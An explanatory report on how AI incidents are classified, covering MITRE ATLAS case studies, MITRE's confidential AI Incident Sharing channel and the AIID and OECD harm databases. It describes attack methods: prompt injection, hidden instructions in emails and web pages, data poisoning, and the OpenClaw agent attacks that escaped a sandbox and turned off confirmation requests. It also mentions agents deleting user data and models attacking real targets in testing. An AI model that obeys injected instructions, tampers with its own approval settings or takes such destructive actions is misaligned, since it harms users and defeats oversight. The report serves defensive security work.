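# Classifying AI incidents by attacker behavior: MITRE ATLAS and the AI Incident Sharing initiative

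## How is an AI incident classified by what the attacker did?

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system fails, causes harm or comes under attack. A record of an incident can describe the attack, the fault or the harm. For example, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day because it had begun to post abuse. The attack was that a group of users deliberately fed the bot offensive language, the fault was that it learned from whatever strangers wrote to it, and the harm was that people received racist messages from a Microsoft product. A collection of records needs an organizing principle, and the choice determines which events are included, since many AI systems do damage without anyone attacking them.

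MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, built ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), a public knowledge base of attacks that target or use AI systems. It records each attack as a series of steps, each with a code from a fixed vocabulary. In 2024 MITRE added AI Incident Sharing, a confidential channel for reporting such attacks. The best-known alternatives, the AI Incident Database and the OECD AI Incidents Monitor, are organized around harm rather than the attacker's actions.

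### Tactics, techniques and procedures

The method comes from ATT&CK, MITRE's older knowledge base of how attackers behave in conventional computer systems. MITRE (2026) describes ATT&CK as a "common language for threat-informed defense", which means choosing defenses according to what attackers are known to do. Any large organization has more weaknesses than it can fix, and attackers will never touch most of them, so it makes sense to start with the ones they use. ATT&CK describes behavior instead of, say, the addresses of hostile servers, partly because learning a new way to break in usually takes an attacker longer than renting a new server, which can be done in an afternoon.

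For example, in late December 2022 someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models. People who installed PyTorch's nightly test version got the malicious copy because the installer gave PyPI priority over other sources. The package collected login keys, the machine's list of user accounts and up to a thousand files from the user's home directory, then sent them out through encrypted domain-name queries.

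MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), the data file for the July 2026 release, divides this attack into three steps: Initial Access through AI Supply Chain Compromise, Collection through Data from Local System, and Exfiltration through Exfiltration via Cyber Means. The first term in each pair is a tactic, the attacker's aim at that stage, and the second is a technique, the method used to pursue that aim. Another attacker could pursue Initial Access with a stolen password, which would change the technique but not the tactic. The ordered steps of this attack, with their tags, make up its procedure.

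ATT&CK is by far the larger of the two collections. MITRE's October 2026 release notes, *Updates* (2026), list 15 tactics and 227 techniques in the section on enterprise networks. ATT&CK as a whole also profiles 182 attacker groups and 61 campaigns, so a defender can look up which groups use which methods.

### From a threat matrix to monthly releases

ATLAS began in October 2020 as the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, MITRE built it with Microsoft and contributors from industry and academia, and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. The matrix is a chart in which each column lists the techniques that serve one tactic. Some techniques have narrower variants, called sub-techniques.

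The early size comes from MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), and the middle row of the table from MITRE's *Updates* (2025).

| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 15 |
| September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| July 2026 | 16 | 101 | 77 | up to 68 |

(The last case study in the July 2026 file is number AML.CS0067, and the numbering starts at zero.)

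The list of methods has more than tripled in five years, while the list of aims has hardly grown. Much of the recent growth concerns AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as sending email or running code. The growth also reflects how many people are now looking for new methods. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies to MITRE's collection. The growth in the table is therefore poor evidence of how fast attacks are increasing.

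The same project moved ATLAS to a monthly release schedule. This complicates coding incidents because technique names change. In September 2025, "LLM Plugin Compromise" became "AI Agent Tool Invocation". Technique AML.T0020 is now "Training Data Poisoning", though parts of the July 2026 file still use the name "Poison Training Data". The number is safer to cite than the name, preferably with the release.

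### What a case study contains

A case study is the ATLAS record of one attack. It opens with a name, a summary and usually some references, followed by a few fixed fields.

- Type is either Incident, for something that happened in the wild, or Exercise, for a research or red-team demonstration. (A red team attacks a system with its owner's consent, or at least for the sake of its security.)
- Actor and target are the people who attacked and the system they attacked. The actor can be "Unknown".
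- Reporter is whoever brought the event to light. Exercises often lack this field, presumably because the researchers who attacked also wrote it up.
- Date comes with a marker for how precise it is: year, month or day.

The steps are listed below these. Each has a number, a tactic, a technique, a sentence or two on what the attacker did, and a link to the next step. The link field holds a list, so it can represent an attack that branches, though the early case studies are linear.

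For longer attacks, the step-by-step format records preparation that a one-line summary would leave out. Two people in China defrauded clients of $77 million through the Shanghai tax office's invoicing system, which verified users by facial recognition. MITRE breaks the scheme into eight steps. The pair bought identity data and face photographs on a black market, registered accounts in the victims' names, and acquired low-cost customized phones, modified phone software and a program that turned still photographs into moving video. They fed the video to the facial recognition service through a virtual camera, passed verification as the victims, and sent out the invoices. The steps show that most of the work was buying data and tools, and that the scheme relied on several of these purchases before the pair reached the AI system.

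The line between Incident and Exercise can be less clear than the definitions suggest. In 2020 researchers at the security firm spiderSilk found that a badly configured server let anyone register for the private code repository of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. MITRE labels the case an Incident and lists the researchers as the actor. The last two steps it lists are hypothetical. Adversaries "could have" downloaded training data, and future releases "could have" been compromised.

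### Technique maturity

Since September 2025 MITRE has also graded the techniques themselves by the evidence that they work. The grade is called technique maturity.

- Feasible: researchers have made the technique work in an academic or research setting.
- Demonstrated: someone has made it work in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- Realized: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

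ATLAS uses the grade Feasible for reconstructing a model's training data from the confidence scores it returns, Demonstrated for adding a trigger to an input so that a secretly altered model misbehaves, and Realized for poisoning training data. Cunningham and Dotter present a filter on the ATLAS website that lets defenders use these grades to separate emerging threats from mature ones.

The filter is useful for a first pass, but a single known case can make a technique Realized, so the grade doesn't measure frequency or damage. A sub-technique can also have a lower grade than its parent technique. Prompt injection means giving a language model text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its original ones. MITRE grades it Realized overall and in its direct form, where the attacker types the text in. The indirect form, where the attacker hides the text in a web page or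 document that the model will read, was still only Demonstrated in July 2026. By then researchers had used hidden instructions in an email to make ChatGPT leak data from a connected Gmail account. A company that runs an email-reading agent and defends only against Realized techniques would leave out indirect prompt injection, which is probably the technique it should worry about most.

### Tay, step by step

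Tay's record, AML.CS0009, has the type Incident and the date 23 March 2016. It lists "4chan Users" as the actor (4chan is an anonymous message board), Tay as the target and Microsoft as the reporter. MITRE codes the attack in four steps.

| Step | What happened | Tactic | Technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attackers wrote to Tay in Twitter messages | AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service |
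| 2 | They coordinated to exploit the loop by which Tay trained on its own conversations | Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data |
| 3 | They sent racist and offensive language repeatedly, using a "repeat after me" command, and so skewed Tay's data | Persistence | Training Data Poisoning |
| 4 | Tay produced abuse unprompted, in conversations with innocent users | Impact | Erode AI Model Integrity |

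Each technique also links to mitigations, MITRE's term for countermeasures. These links are meant to make the coding useful to defenders, though how much they help varies from step to step.

The first tag mostly helps by ruling out other means of access. The attackers used the product as any customer would, without stealing a password or breaking into a server. MITRE lists logging as one countermeasure for this technique, to detect whether sensitive information about the model has reached an attacker. That would have done little to protect Tay, because its attackers wanted to feed it content rather than extract information. Microsoft could hardly have blocked public access either, since it built the bot to talk to the public.

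The second tag is more valuable because it treats a tweet to Tay as training data from an outside supplier, whereas a product manager would see a customer using the service. Defenders know how to deal with suppliers. MITRE's countermeasures include tracking where each part of a dataset came from and deliberately sending untrusted data down the same path to see whether anything stops it.

The third tag shifts the defender's attention from the route to the data itself. MITRE again recommends a rehearsal, which involves inserting some poisoned records and checking whether the team notices the model drifting and can roll it back. Rollback matters because, by MITRE's definition of the technique, the bad behavior may persist after the poisoned data is gone, so deleting the tweets would not necessarily have fixed Tay.

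The last tag describes the loss. It is mainly useful for finding other attacks that caused the same kind of loss, such as a Berkeley experiment that made Google Translate and another service produce vulgar output and drop sentences.

Lookups of this kind are the best argument for the method because they connect incidents that seem unrelated. Another ATLAS case concerns VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files. Someone took a known piece of ransomware, generated many mutated copies and uploaded them. Several security vendors then began classifying the files as that ransomware, even though most of them would not run. This record and the one for the foul-mouthed chatbot share two consecutive tags, AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data followed by Training Data Poisoning. Both victims had a system that learned from whatever the public sent in.

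### Where the coding could have gone otherwise

Persistence looks like the strangest tag in Tay's record. MITRE defines this tactic as keeping a foothold, for example after a restart or a change of credentials. Tay's attackers had no foothold to keep, since anyone with a Twitter account could write to the bot at any time, but the effect of their messages persisted.

A coder who finds this a bad fit can't move the step to another column, because MITRE's matrix lists Training Data Poisoning only under Persistence. Of the 101 techniques, 93 belong to exactly one tactic, so choosing one of them also determines the tactic. For Tay, the coder could instead use a neighboring technique in the current vocabulary, Poison AI Model, which covers training a model on poisoned data. MITRE lists it under both Persistence and AI Attack Staging, the tactic for preparing an attack on a model. Coding the third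 step as staging makes it preparation for the damage in the fourth, which seems closer to what the 4chan users were doing.

The final step could also be read differently. Erode AI Model Integrity describes wearing down confidence in a system "over time", but Tay lasted less than a day. ATLAS also has a technique called Reputational Harm, which lists scandals among its examples. Tay caused a scandal, and Microsoft publicly apologized for it. In July 2026, Reputational Harm was graded only Demonstrated. If the coder had added it to Tay as a fifth step, the technique would apparently have met the definition of Realized. The maturity grades therefore depend partly on small, case-by-case coding decisions.

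The coder has more discretion with the eight techniques that have more than one tactic. Evade AI Model, which means getting an input past a model that should have caught it, can count as Initial Access, Defense Evasion or Impact. In the Shanghai tax fraud it is Initial Access, which is reasonable because fooling the face scanner let the fraudsters in. The other two labels are harder to distinguish. ATLAS classifies getting malware past the antivirus product Cylance as Defense Evasion, but getting malicious emails past the email filter ProofPoint as Impact. In both cases, researchers got something harmful past AI-based security software, which is nearly word for word how MITRE describes Defense Evasion. Anyone who counts tactics across the case studies will count these two attacks under different tactics, and it's hard to see what difference between them would justify that.

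### Keeping up with ATT&CK

Fourteen of the 16 ATLAS tactics link to a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two, AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, exist only in ATLAS. Some techniques also link to ATT&CK entries, such as Phishing and Valid Accounts, while others, such as Training Data Poisoning, do not. A security team can therefore describe the ordinary parts of an attack in terms it already uses and use the AI-specific codes for the rest.

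The links between ATLAS and ATT&CK are not updated automatically when ATT&CK changes. On 28 April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, according to that month's release notes, *Updates* (2026). The security company SCYTHE explains that Stealth covers hiding, while Defense Impairment covers breaking the defender's ability to detect anything at all. The July 2026 release of ATLAS still had a single Defense Evasion tactic.

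It also still linked to ATT&CK's tactic number TA0005, which used to mean Defense Evasion. As SCYTHE notes, that number now belongs to Stealth, and Defense Impairment has a new one. The mismatch is harmless for some ATLAS techniques. Slipping malware past a detector, for example, is a way of hiding, so it fits reasonably well under Stealth. Modify AI Agent Configuration fits less well because it includes tampering with an agent's security settings and approval requirements, which looks much more like impairment. Until MITRE sorts the 15 techniques under Defense Evasion between the two tactics, a team that merges its ATLAS and ATT&CK records by following the links will count some impairment as stealth.

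ATT&CK now overlaps with ATLAS. Its October 2026 release added AI-focused techniques, and 三村 (2026) reports in *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* that these include prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents. ATLAS has had a code for prompt injection since 2023 and one for stealing data through an agent's tools since 2025. Two analysts can now code the same attack correctly with entirely different code numbers, so an incident record needs to state which vocabulary and release it uses.

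## How does MITRE's AI Incident Sharing work, and what has it produced?

ATLAS depends heavily on published attacks. A bank that discovers someone fooling its fraud detector has good reasons to keep quiet, even though other banks with similar detectors would want to know. MITRE created AI Incident Sharing to collect such cases in confidence.

AI Incident Sharing grew out of Secure AI, a research project at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, whose member companies fund and take part in its work. Sundar (2024), in *Industry Leaders Expand Threat Informed Defense to AI Enabled Systems*, dates the project's start to 11 June 2024. One of the project's aims was to expand ATLAS through "incident sharing metrics and mechanisms". MITRE opened the reporting site that September and announced it on 2 October.

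In its announcement, MITRE (2024) named 16 collaborators, including Microsoft, Intel, CrowdStrike, Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, HCA Healthcare and Verizon Business. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them. At launch, the channel therefore had closer ties to companies that run and defend AI systems than to those that train the largest models.

### What happens to a report

Anyone can file a report on the public site. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) lists the information that defenders need: the affected AI artifacts (such as a model or a dataset), the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected.

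The ShadowRay attack, added to ATLAS in the same release, is an example of what might go under these headings. Ray is software for spreading AI workloads over many machines, and by default it accepted jobs without authorization. For seven months, unknown attackers used this to steal sensitive information and mine cryptocurrency. Colter and colleagues cite an estimate that the hijacked machines and computing time were worth almost $1 billion. In a report, the affected system would be the exposed Ray machines, the users would be the companies running them, and the entry for the attacker would be nearly empty.

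MITRE based the record on a bundle in STIX 2.1, a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats. A bundle groups separate entries, such as those for an attacker or a piece of malware, with the links between them. Security software can read it without anyone retyping the information. Colter and colleagues also converted the ATLAS matrix to STIX, so a report can in principle link directly to the techniques the attacker used.

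The form has few mandatory fields. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*, MITRE's Christina Liaghati says this was a deliberate choice to make sharing easier. The records are probably uneven as a result, because victims often don't know who attacked them or how the attack began, and an optional field gives them little reason to find out.

According to Liaghati and Baker (2024), MITRE then receives the report under a data sharing agreement, keeps it in a protected database, and can anonymize it before passing it to a group of trusted contributors. Recipients shouldn't learn who the victim was, though MITRE presumably does. Liaghati and Baker also planned dashboards of aggregate trends, but showed only a "notional" concept. After the launch, they were still asking organizations to beta test the submission system, and they invited reports of successful red-team exercises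 as well as incidents.

Accounts differ on what submitters get in return. IT Brew described an exchange of information for membership in the group that receives it. In its announcement, MITRE promises only to consider the submitter's organization for membership, and gives no criteria.

According to the announcement, AI Incident Sharing accepts reports of accidents as well as attacks, so its scope is wider than that of ATLAS. A company whose coding agent deletes a production database by mistake can report it, but would have no attacker to enter, and ATLAS has no technique for mistakes that no attacker caused.

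### Part vulnerability list, part aviation safety program

MITRE compares AI Incident Sharing to two programs it already runs. It operates Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list of security flaws, for the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) pools protected aviation safety data so analysts can spot hazards early.

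AI Incident Sharing resembles CVE mostly in that outsiders can submit information, which ends up in structured records. But a CVE entry is public and describes a flaw in a product, while an incident report stays within a closed group and describes an event. ShadowRay illustrates why defenders need both. The flaw in Ray had a CVE number, but security scans left it out because people disagreed about whether it was a flaw or a feature. A confidential report from one victim could have told other Ray users that attackers were exploiting it, regardless of that dispute.

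ASIAS is the closer model for what MITRE does after it receives a report, which is to protect the data and look for trends across organizations that may be competitors. But sharing reports of attacks carries a risk that sharing reports of aviation hazards doesn't, because attackers might read them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) draws a similar contrast, saying that sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks, whereas sharing safety hazards is critical to learning. MITRE therefore has a better reason than aviation does to limit who sees the reports, but this excludes most defenders.

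Anonymity may also be harder to provide than in aviation, where many airlines fly the same aircraft, because AI products can be one of a kind. A confidential report about Tay would have identified Microsoft even with every name removed.

A firm that reports gets a chance to see other firms' incidents, and Liaghati says anonymization removes the worry about reputational damage. Access can be an incentive to take part. Wei and Heim note that it makes companies more willing to join inquiries by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents. But the first firms to report benefit least, because the database has little in it yet, and they still have to do the legal work and risk exposure. MITRE's announcement also doesn't mention legal protection, whereas NASA, which runs a separate confidential reporting system for US aviation, can offer reporters some protection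 from liability.

### Goals for 2025 and results by May 2026

*Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2025) set out four goals for the project's second phase. A year later, Cunningham and Dotter reported the results.

| Goal for 2025 | Results reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| Expand ATLAS | More than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies; monthly releases; an interactive map of the knowledge base |
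| Speed up AI incident sharing | A first Rapid Response Report; nothing on the confidential channel |
| Produce verifiable, reproducible vulnerability reports | Nothing reported |
| Emulate attacks on AI systems | Guidance and first scenarios, including prompt injection against company chatbots; code still awaiting public release |

The project clearly succeeded in expanding ATLAS. It also made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques and case studies, but they can do that without using the confidential channel. The Rapid Response Report is the only listed result that resembles faster incident sharing.

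### The OpenClaw investigation

Cunningham and Dotter don't name the report, but it is very likely the OpenClaw investigation of 9 February 2026. MITRE (2026) describes that investigation as rapid and as the first in a broader series. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, also thanks the Secure AI project lead for contributing to it.

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act across a user's applications without constant supervision. MITRE investigated it using four findings by security researchers, dated between 25 January and 3 February, and wrote up each as an ATLAS case study. No single breach prompted the investigation.

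- A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control interfaces exposed on the public internet. The agent's configuration file gave access to credentials for connected applications, and prompts typed into the chat window led to full control of the container in which the agent ran.
- Researchers hid a malicious prompt in a "skill", an add-on for the agent, and shared it on a public registry. They also exploited API flaws to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
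- A researcher found that a single click on a malicious link could hand over the user's machine. The attack changed the agent's configuration and escaped its sandbox, after which an attacker could turn off requests for confirmation and run commands directly.
- Researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer wrote a web page with hidden instructions that imitated OpenClaw's own control markers. These got the agent to run a script, which planted lasting instructions in its future prompts and let an attacker send new commands from a remote server.

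MITRE published only six days after the last of these. It identified seven new techniques and listed countermeasures for most of the techniques in its table, though three entries are marked "Still Under Investigation".

MITRE also combined the attacks into a graph to find recurring techniques, such as prompt injection and changes to the agent's configuration. Sundar describes these as chokepoints "that adversaries rely on". That goes beyond the evidence, because all four cases came from researchers. The graph shows which techniques researchers tried successfully, and criminals may prefer more ordinary ones.

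Nothing in the investigation suggests that the confidential channel was a source. MITRE credits incidents reported by the AI security community and mentions the channel only at the end, where it invites readers to report more.

### How many reports?

MITRE does not appear to have published how many reports it has received or how many organizations receive the data. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* (2026) counts 17 members in Secure AI, the Center's largest project ever, and invites readers to join the sharing platform, but joining the research project is different from sharing incidents. Liaghati and Baker's figure of more than 150 organizations doesn't measure incident sharing either, since it refers to organizations engaged with ATLAS.

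Without these counts, outsiders can't tell whether the channel is busy or nearly unused. They also can't tell whether the reports come from many industries or a handful of banks, how long MITRE takes to pass on a warning, or whether any ATLAS case study began as a confidential report. MITRE could publish a total without identifying anyone, so confidentiality doesn't fully explain why the counts are missing.

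Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues (2024) compared nine collections of AI incidents in *Position*, a paper they later revised. They found only one that used anonymous reports, an academic study with 32 incidents. A few dozen good reports would therefore make MITRE's database a substantial source by the standards of the field.

### A fuller record

Bieringer and colleagues want incident reports to contain much more than MITRE requires. They consider adapting existing cybersecurity reporting to AI "doomed to fail", and MITRE did roughly that when it started from STIX. They argue that conventional reporting covers well-defined bugs, usually in software that others can inspect and the supplier can fix, whereas AI companies often keep their models and data secret, the same kind of attack can work on almost any model, and there may be no fix. Since ATLAS and similar catalogs already list the weaknesses,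 Bieringer and colleagues think incident reports should establish which ones attackers exploit and whether the same attack would work elsewhere.

A short form is likely to miss details needed for a full record of an AI incident, such as the model's version, architecture and training, the origin of its components, the attacker's access, and the guardrails in place. A full record would also include both the intended and the actual use of the system, because someone may have attacked a healthcare bot while it was giving legal advice.

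The paper also proposes a way to handle incidents where the victim can't share its model. Suppose a certain string makes a company's chatbot repeat sensitive training data. Investigators could try the same kind of string on a public model, and other companies could then check their own systems without seeing the original model. This only works if the investigators have correctly identified the cause, which the paper says may be hard or impossible.

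The proposal's weak point is the work it creates. Bieringer and colleagues also want reporting to be quick, because they think attacks on AI could be very frequent. They propose reusing existing documents such as model cards, which describe a model's design and intended use. That suits a developer, but a hospital that bought the system may be the one to notice the attack, and it may not have these documents. A short form seems better for a first report, provided MITRE can ask questions later. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes among its unsettled questions how much information to require at each stage and how to balance fixed categories with free text.

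The dispute about format may matter less than it seems, since STIX allows custom fields and MITRE could add most of these details to its existing records. Reconciling MITRE's form with those designed around harm would be harder. Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* presents a standard set of data elements for AI incident reports, but it is limited to harm-related incidents. Bieringer and colleagues found that none of the 29 fields in an OECD format focuses on the attacker.

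The US standards institute NIST is also treating the two kinds of event separately. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation for a May 2026 workshop, outlines plans for one workstream on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. MITRE uses the same form for reports of both attacks and accidents.

### Voluntary reports, mandatory reports and near misses

Wei and Heim looked for lessons in nine safety-critical US industries, including nuclear power, aviation, pesticides and dams. They excluded attacks on AI systems, so their advice applies only partly to MITRE's channel.

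Researchers have found that reporting systems rarely serve both learning and accountability, because companies won't volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. The Federal Aviation Administration addressed this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, run its voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System. MITRE can't fine anyone either, which is probably its main advantage over a government regulator in collecting reports.

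Because MITRE's channel is voluntary, the firms with the most to hide may not report to it. According to Wei and Heim, China, the European Union, California and South Korea had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI by November 2025. California's law covers certain security incidents as well as safety incidents. Another presentation at NIST's May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes a formal notice to a government body from the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments. Mandatory reporting needn't replace MITRE's channel, since a company could file the required notice with a regulator and still send MITRE the technical details.

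Wei and Heim also count near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't) as incidents. MITRE's announcement doesn't mention near misses. It does invite submissions of red-team exercises, which provide some of the same information, but a planned test reveals less about real attackers than a failed attack does.

NVIDIA's Open Secure AI Alliance announced a proposal for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on 4 August 2026, with near misses as a central part. Muncaster (2026) reports in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that more than 120 technology organizations published the plans. Companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, and SAFE would promptly notify affected organizations. Reviews would cover everything from the model to its human operators, and no single vendor could control the findings.

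The proposal came after models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real targets during testing. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Muncaster that such failures result in neither a patch nor a published vulnerability identifier. He expects the most valuable reports to be about agents that probe a boundary and fail to get past it, since nobody publishes those.

SAFE also differs from MITRE's channel in what it would release. Its backers suggest turning confidential reports into public tests, detection rules and recommended settings. Defenders outside the group could then benefit without seeing the reports, which would ease the problem of sharing reports only within a small group. It would be hard to write a detection rule specific enough to be useful without revealing the victim or showing attackers what to try.

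In August 2026 SAFE was still a draft with an open call for contributions. The Linux Foundation justified it by saying there was "no broadly adopted community framework" for confidentially sharing AI operational failures. MITRE's channel had been open for almost two years by then. The foundation isn't neutral, since it was promoting an alternative, but without figures from MITRE, its remark is one of the few public clues to how widely companies use the channel.

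## How do harm-centered databases record the same events?

The AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD AI Incidents Monitor (AIM) are public and work mainly from news stories about harm, so neither depends on reports from victims. Both cover incidents such as a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian or a scammer cloning someone's voice. They can also include an attack on an AI system, but because of its consequences rather than because it was an attack.

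### Two definitions of an incident

Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, define an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is "implicated". They use "alleged" because the editors don't rule on whether every claim is true. "Implicated" is a but-for test, meaning that this particular harm probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The system needn't be the main cause.

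If a robot moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power, the event counts as near harm because something outside the system prevented the injury. If the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down, the event usually doesn't count. The AIID has a separate category, the "issue", for harm that has yet to happen or be discovered.

The OECD is an intergovernmental organization whose members are mostly wealthy democracies. In OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to at least one of four kinds of harm:

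- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. The robot that a worker had to switch off would therefore be an incident in the AIID but presumably only a hazard in AIM. Wei and Heim note that the field still had no agreed definition in July 2025.

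The AIID's rules exclude much of what security researchers do. Atherton and McGregor classify a paper about a theoretical attack as an "issue", and they normally leave out proof-of-concept demonstrations that harmed nobody. This would exclude many of the cases that ATLAS labels Exercises. A failed attack can still qualify as "near harm" if it had a real target, the harm was credible, and an outside intervention or a failed step prevented the harm.

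### How AIID editors build a record

The AIID keeps evidence separate from events. Each news story, court filing or company statement is a "report", and editors attach it to an "incident ID", their own short account of what happened. A later lawsuit or apology normally joins the existing record instead of starting a new one. The editors write a cautious title, with words like "reportedly" where needed, and a neutral description of about 500 characters. They also fill in four fields: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the implicated systems.

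None of these fields is specifically for attackers. Atherton and McGregor put attackers under "deployer", along with employers, schools and police departments, because their definition covers anyone who intentionally used the system. This works well for a scammer with a voice-cloning tool but less well when someone breaks into a company's chatbot, because the attacker and the victim can end up in the same field.

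Researchers can add further labels through taxonomies. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses two. One, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates tangible harm, such as an observable injury or loss, from intangible harm. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two annotators classify each incident independently before a peer review. The Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy covers what the system was for, how it worked and why it failed. Its annotators mark each label as known or potential.

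In 2024 the two taxonomies covered 214 and 188 of the more than 750 incidents in the database, so a search that relies on either one misses most of the collection. The second is closer to ATLAS because it deals with causes. But it records technical failures, and a deepfake generator that produces a convincing deepfake hasn't failed. Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy fits badly when someone uses a working system maliciously.

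### Events without clear edges

Editors also have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the problematic components came into use. It is also unclear when the harm ended, since many children went into foster care. The database could treat the scandal as one incident or as thousands, one for each family.

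A popular translation service can make the same offensive mistake for many users, and a separate record for each occurrence would be useless. The AIID groups such events as "variants" if they share a system, a cause and a type of harm. This rule is hard to apply to car accidents when the reports give no technical details, because nobody can tell whether two crashes had the same cause.

Some harms don't have identifiable victims. One AIID record concerns YouTube's alleged tendency to recommend videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the election. Paeth and colleagues aren't sure that any individual viewer was harmed, but they include such cases because polarization may harm society.

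For disinformation campaigns, the 2026 guide lets editors create one record for the campaign and another for a notable event within it. This makes both easier to find, but a simple count can include the same harm twice. Deciding what counts as a single incident is also a problem in ATLAS, where the ShadowRay case study covers seven months of attacks on many companies.

### How AIM builds a record

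AIM leaves most of these decisions to software. The OECD gets its stories from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. Since November 2024, the process has had five steps.

1. The OECD retrieves events with AI-related tags, such as facial recognition or self-driving cars. There are about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant. A larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
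3. The models classify the individual articles in the same way. If they disagree with the event's label, the most common label among the articles wins.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and other details from three of the articles.
5. Software finds the ten most similar entries already in AIM, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The details in step 4 draw on the OECD's common reporting framework of 2025, the 29-field format with no field focused on the attacker. An AIM entry displays about a dozen fields. For example, OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* has an entry from 9 November 2026 about a law professor whose lecture notes Anthropic's Claude deleted by accident. Besides the title, date, country and summary, it gives the following:

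- AI principles at stake: robustness and digital security, and safety
- Industry: education and training
- Affected stakeholders: consumers
- Harm type: economic or property
- Autonomy level: low, with a human in the loop
- AI system task: chatbots and content generation

Some entries also give the business function. These fields help policymakers see which industries suffer which kinds of harm, but a security team would learn little from them about how to stop an attack. The OECD is developing an open submission process based on the same framework and plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions.

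Some of the models' labels are odd. The same listing includes a warning from Hyderabad's police commissioner about hackers who use AI agents. The summary mentions "significant financial fraud", but the reason given below it for the label "hazard" is that no harm has occurred. Norway's restrictions on new data centers and a Turkish plan for drone corridors are also labeled hazards. Both arguably fit the OECD's definition, which shows how broad the phrase "could plausibly lead to" is.

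### What the totals count

The OECD listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 10 November 2026, up from about 17,629 on 14 September. That increase suggests a rate of roughly 23 a day, or 700 a month. The estimate is rough because the OECD is also reprocessing entries from before November 2024, which could change the total without any new events. Its methodology page gives two different averages, around 10 a day and 30 a day.

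The AIID is much smaller. Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counts 148 new incident IDs from May to July 2026, or about 49 a month. Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) counts 108 in the three months to the end of January, or 36 a month. The home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, featured Incident 1697 on 21 September 2026, and the database's page on *Large language model developers* includes Incident 1783. The total number of incidents is probably a little lower than the highest ID, because editors merge duplicates and sometimes remove records.

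AIM therefore adds about 14 entries for each one in the AIID. Much of that gap must come from automation and the inclusion of hazards, so the ratio doesn't measure how many incidents the AIID misses. AIM also makes errors that raise or lower its count. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, which raises the count, while some entries combine unrelated events, which lowers it.

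The AIID's totals depend on what its editors choose to research. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's election and searched back through the local press. As a result, 15 of the 148 new records concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to use such clusters to measure how often harm occurs. The search was still worthwhile because most of these events had received little or no attention abroad.

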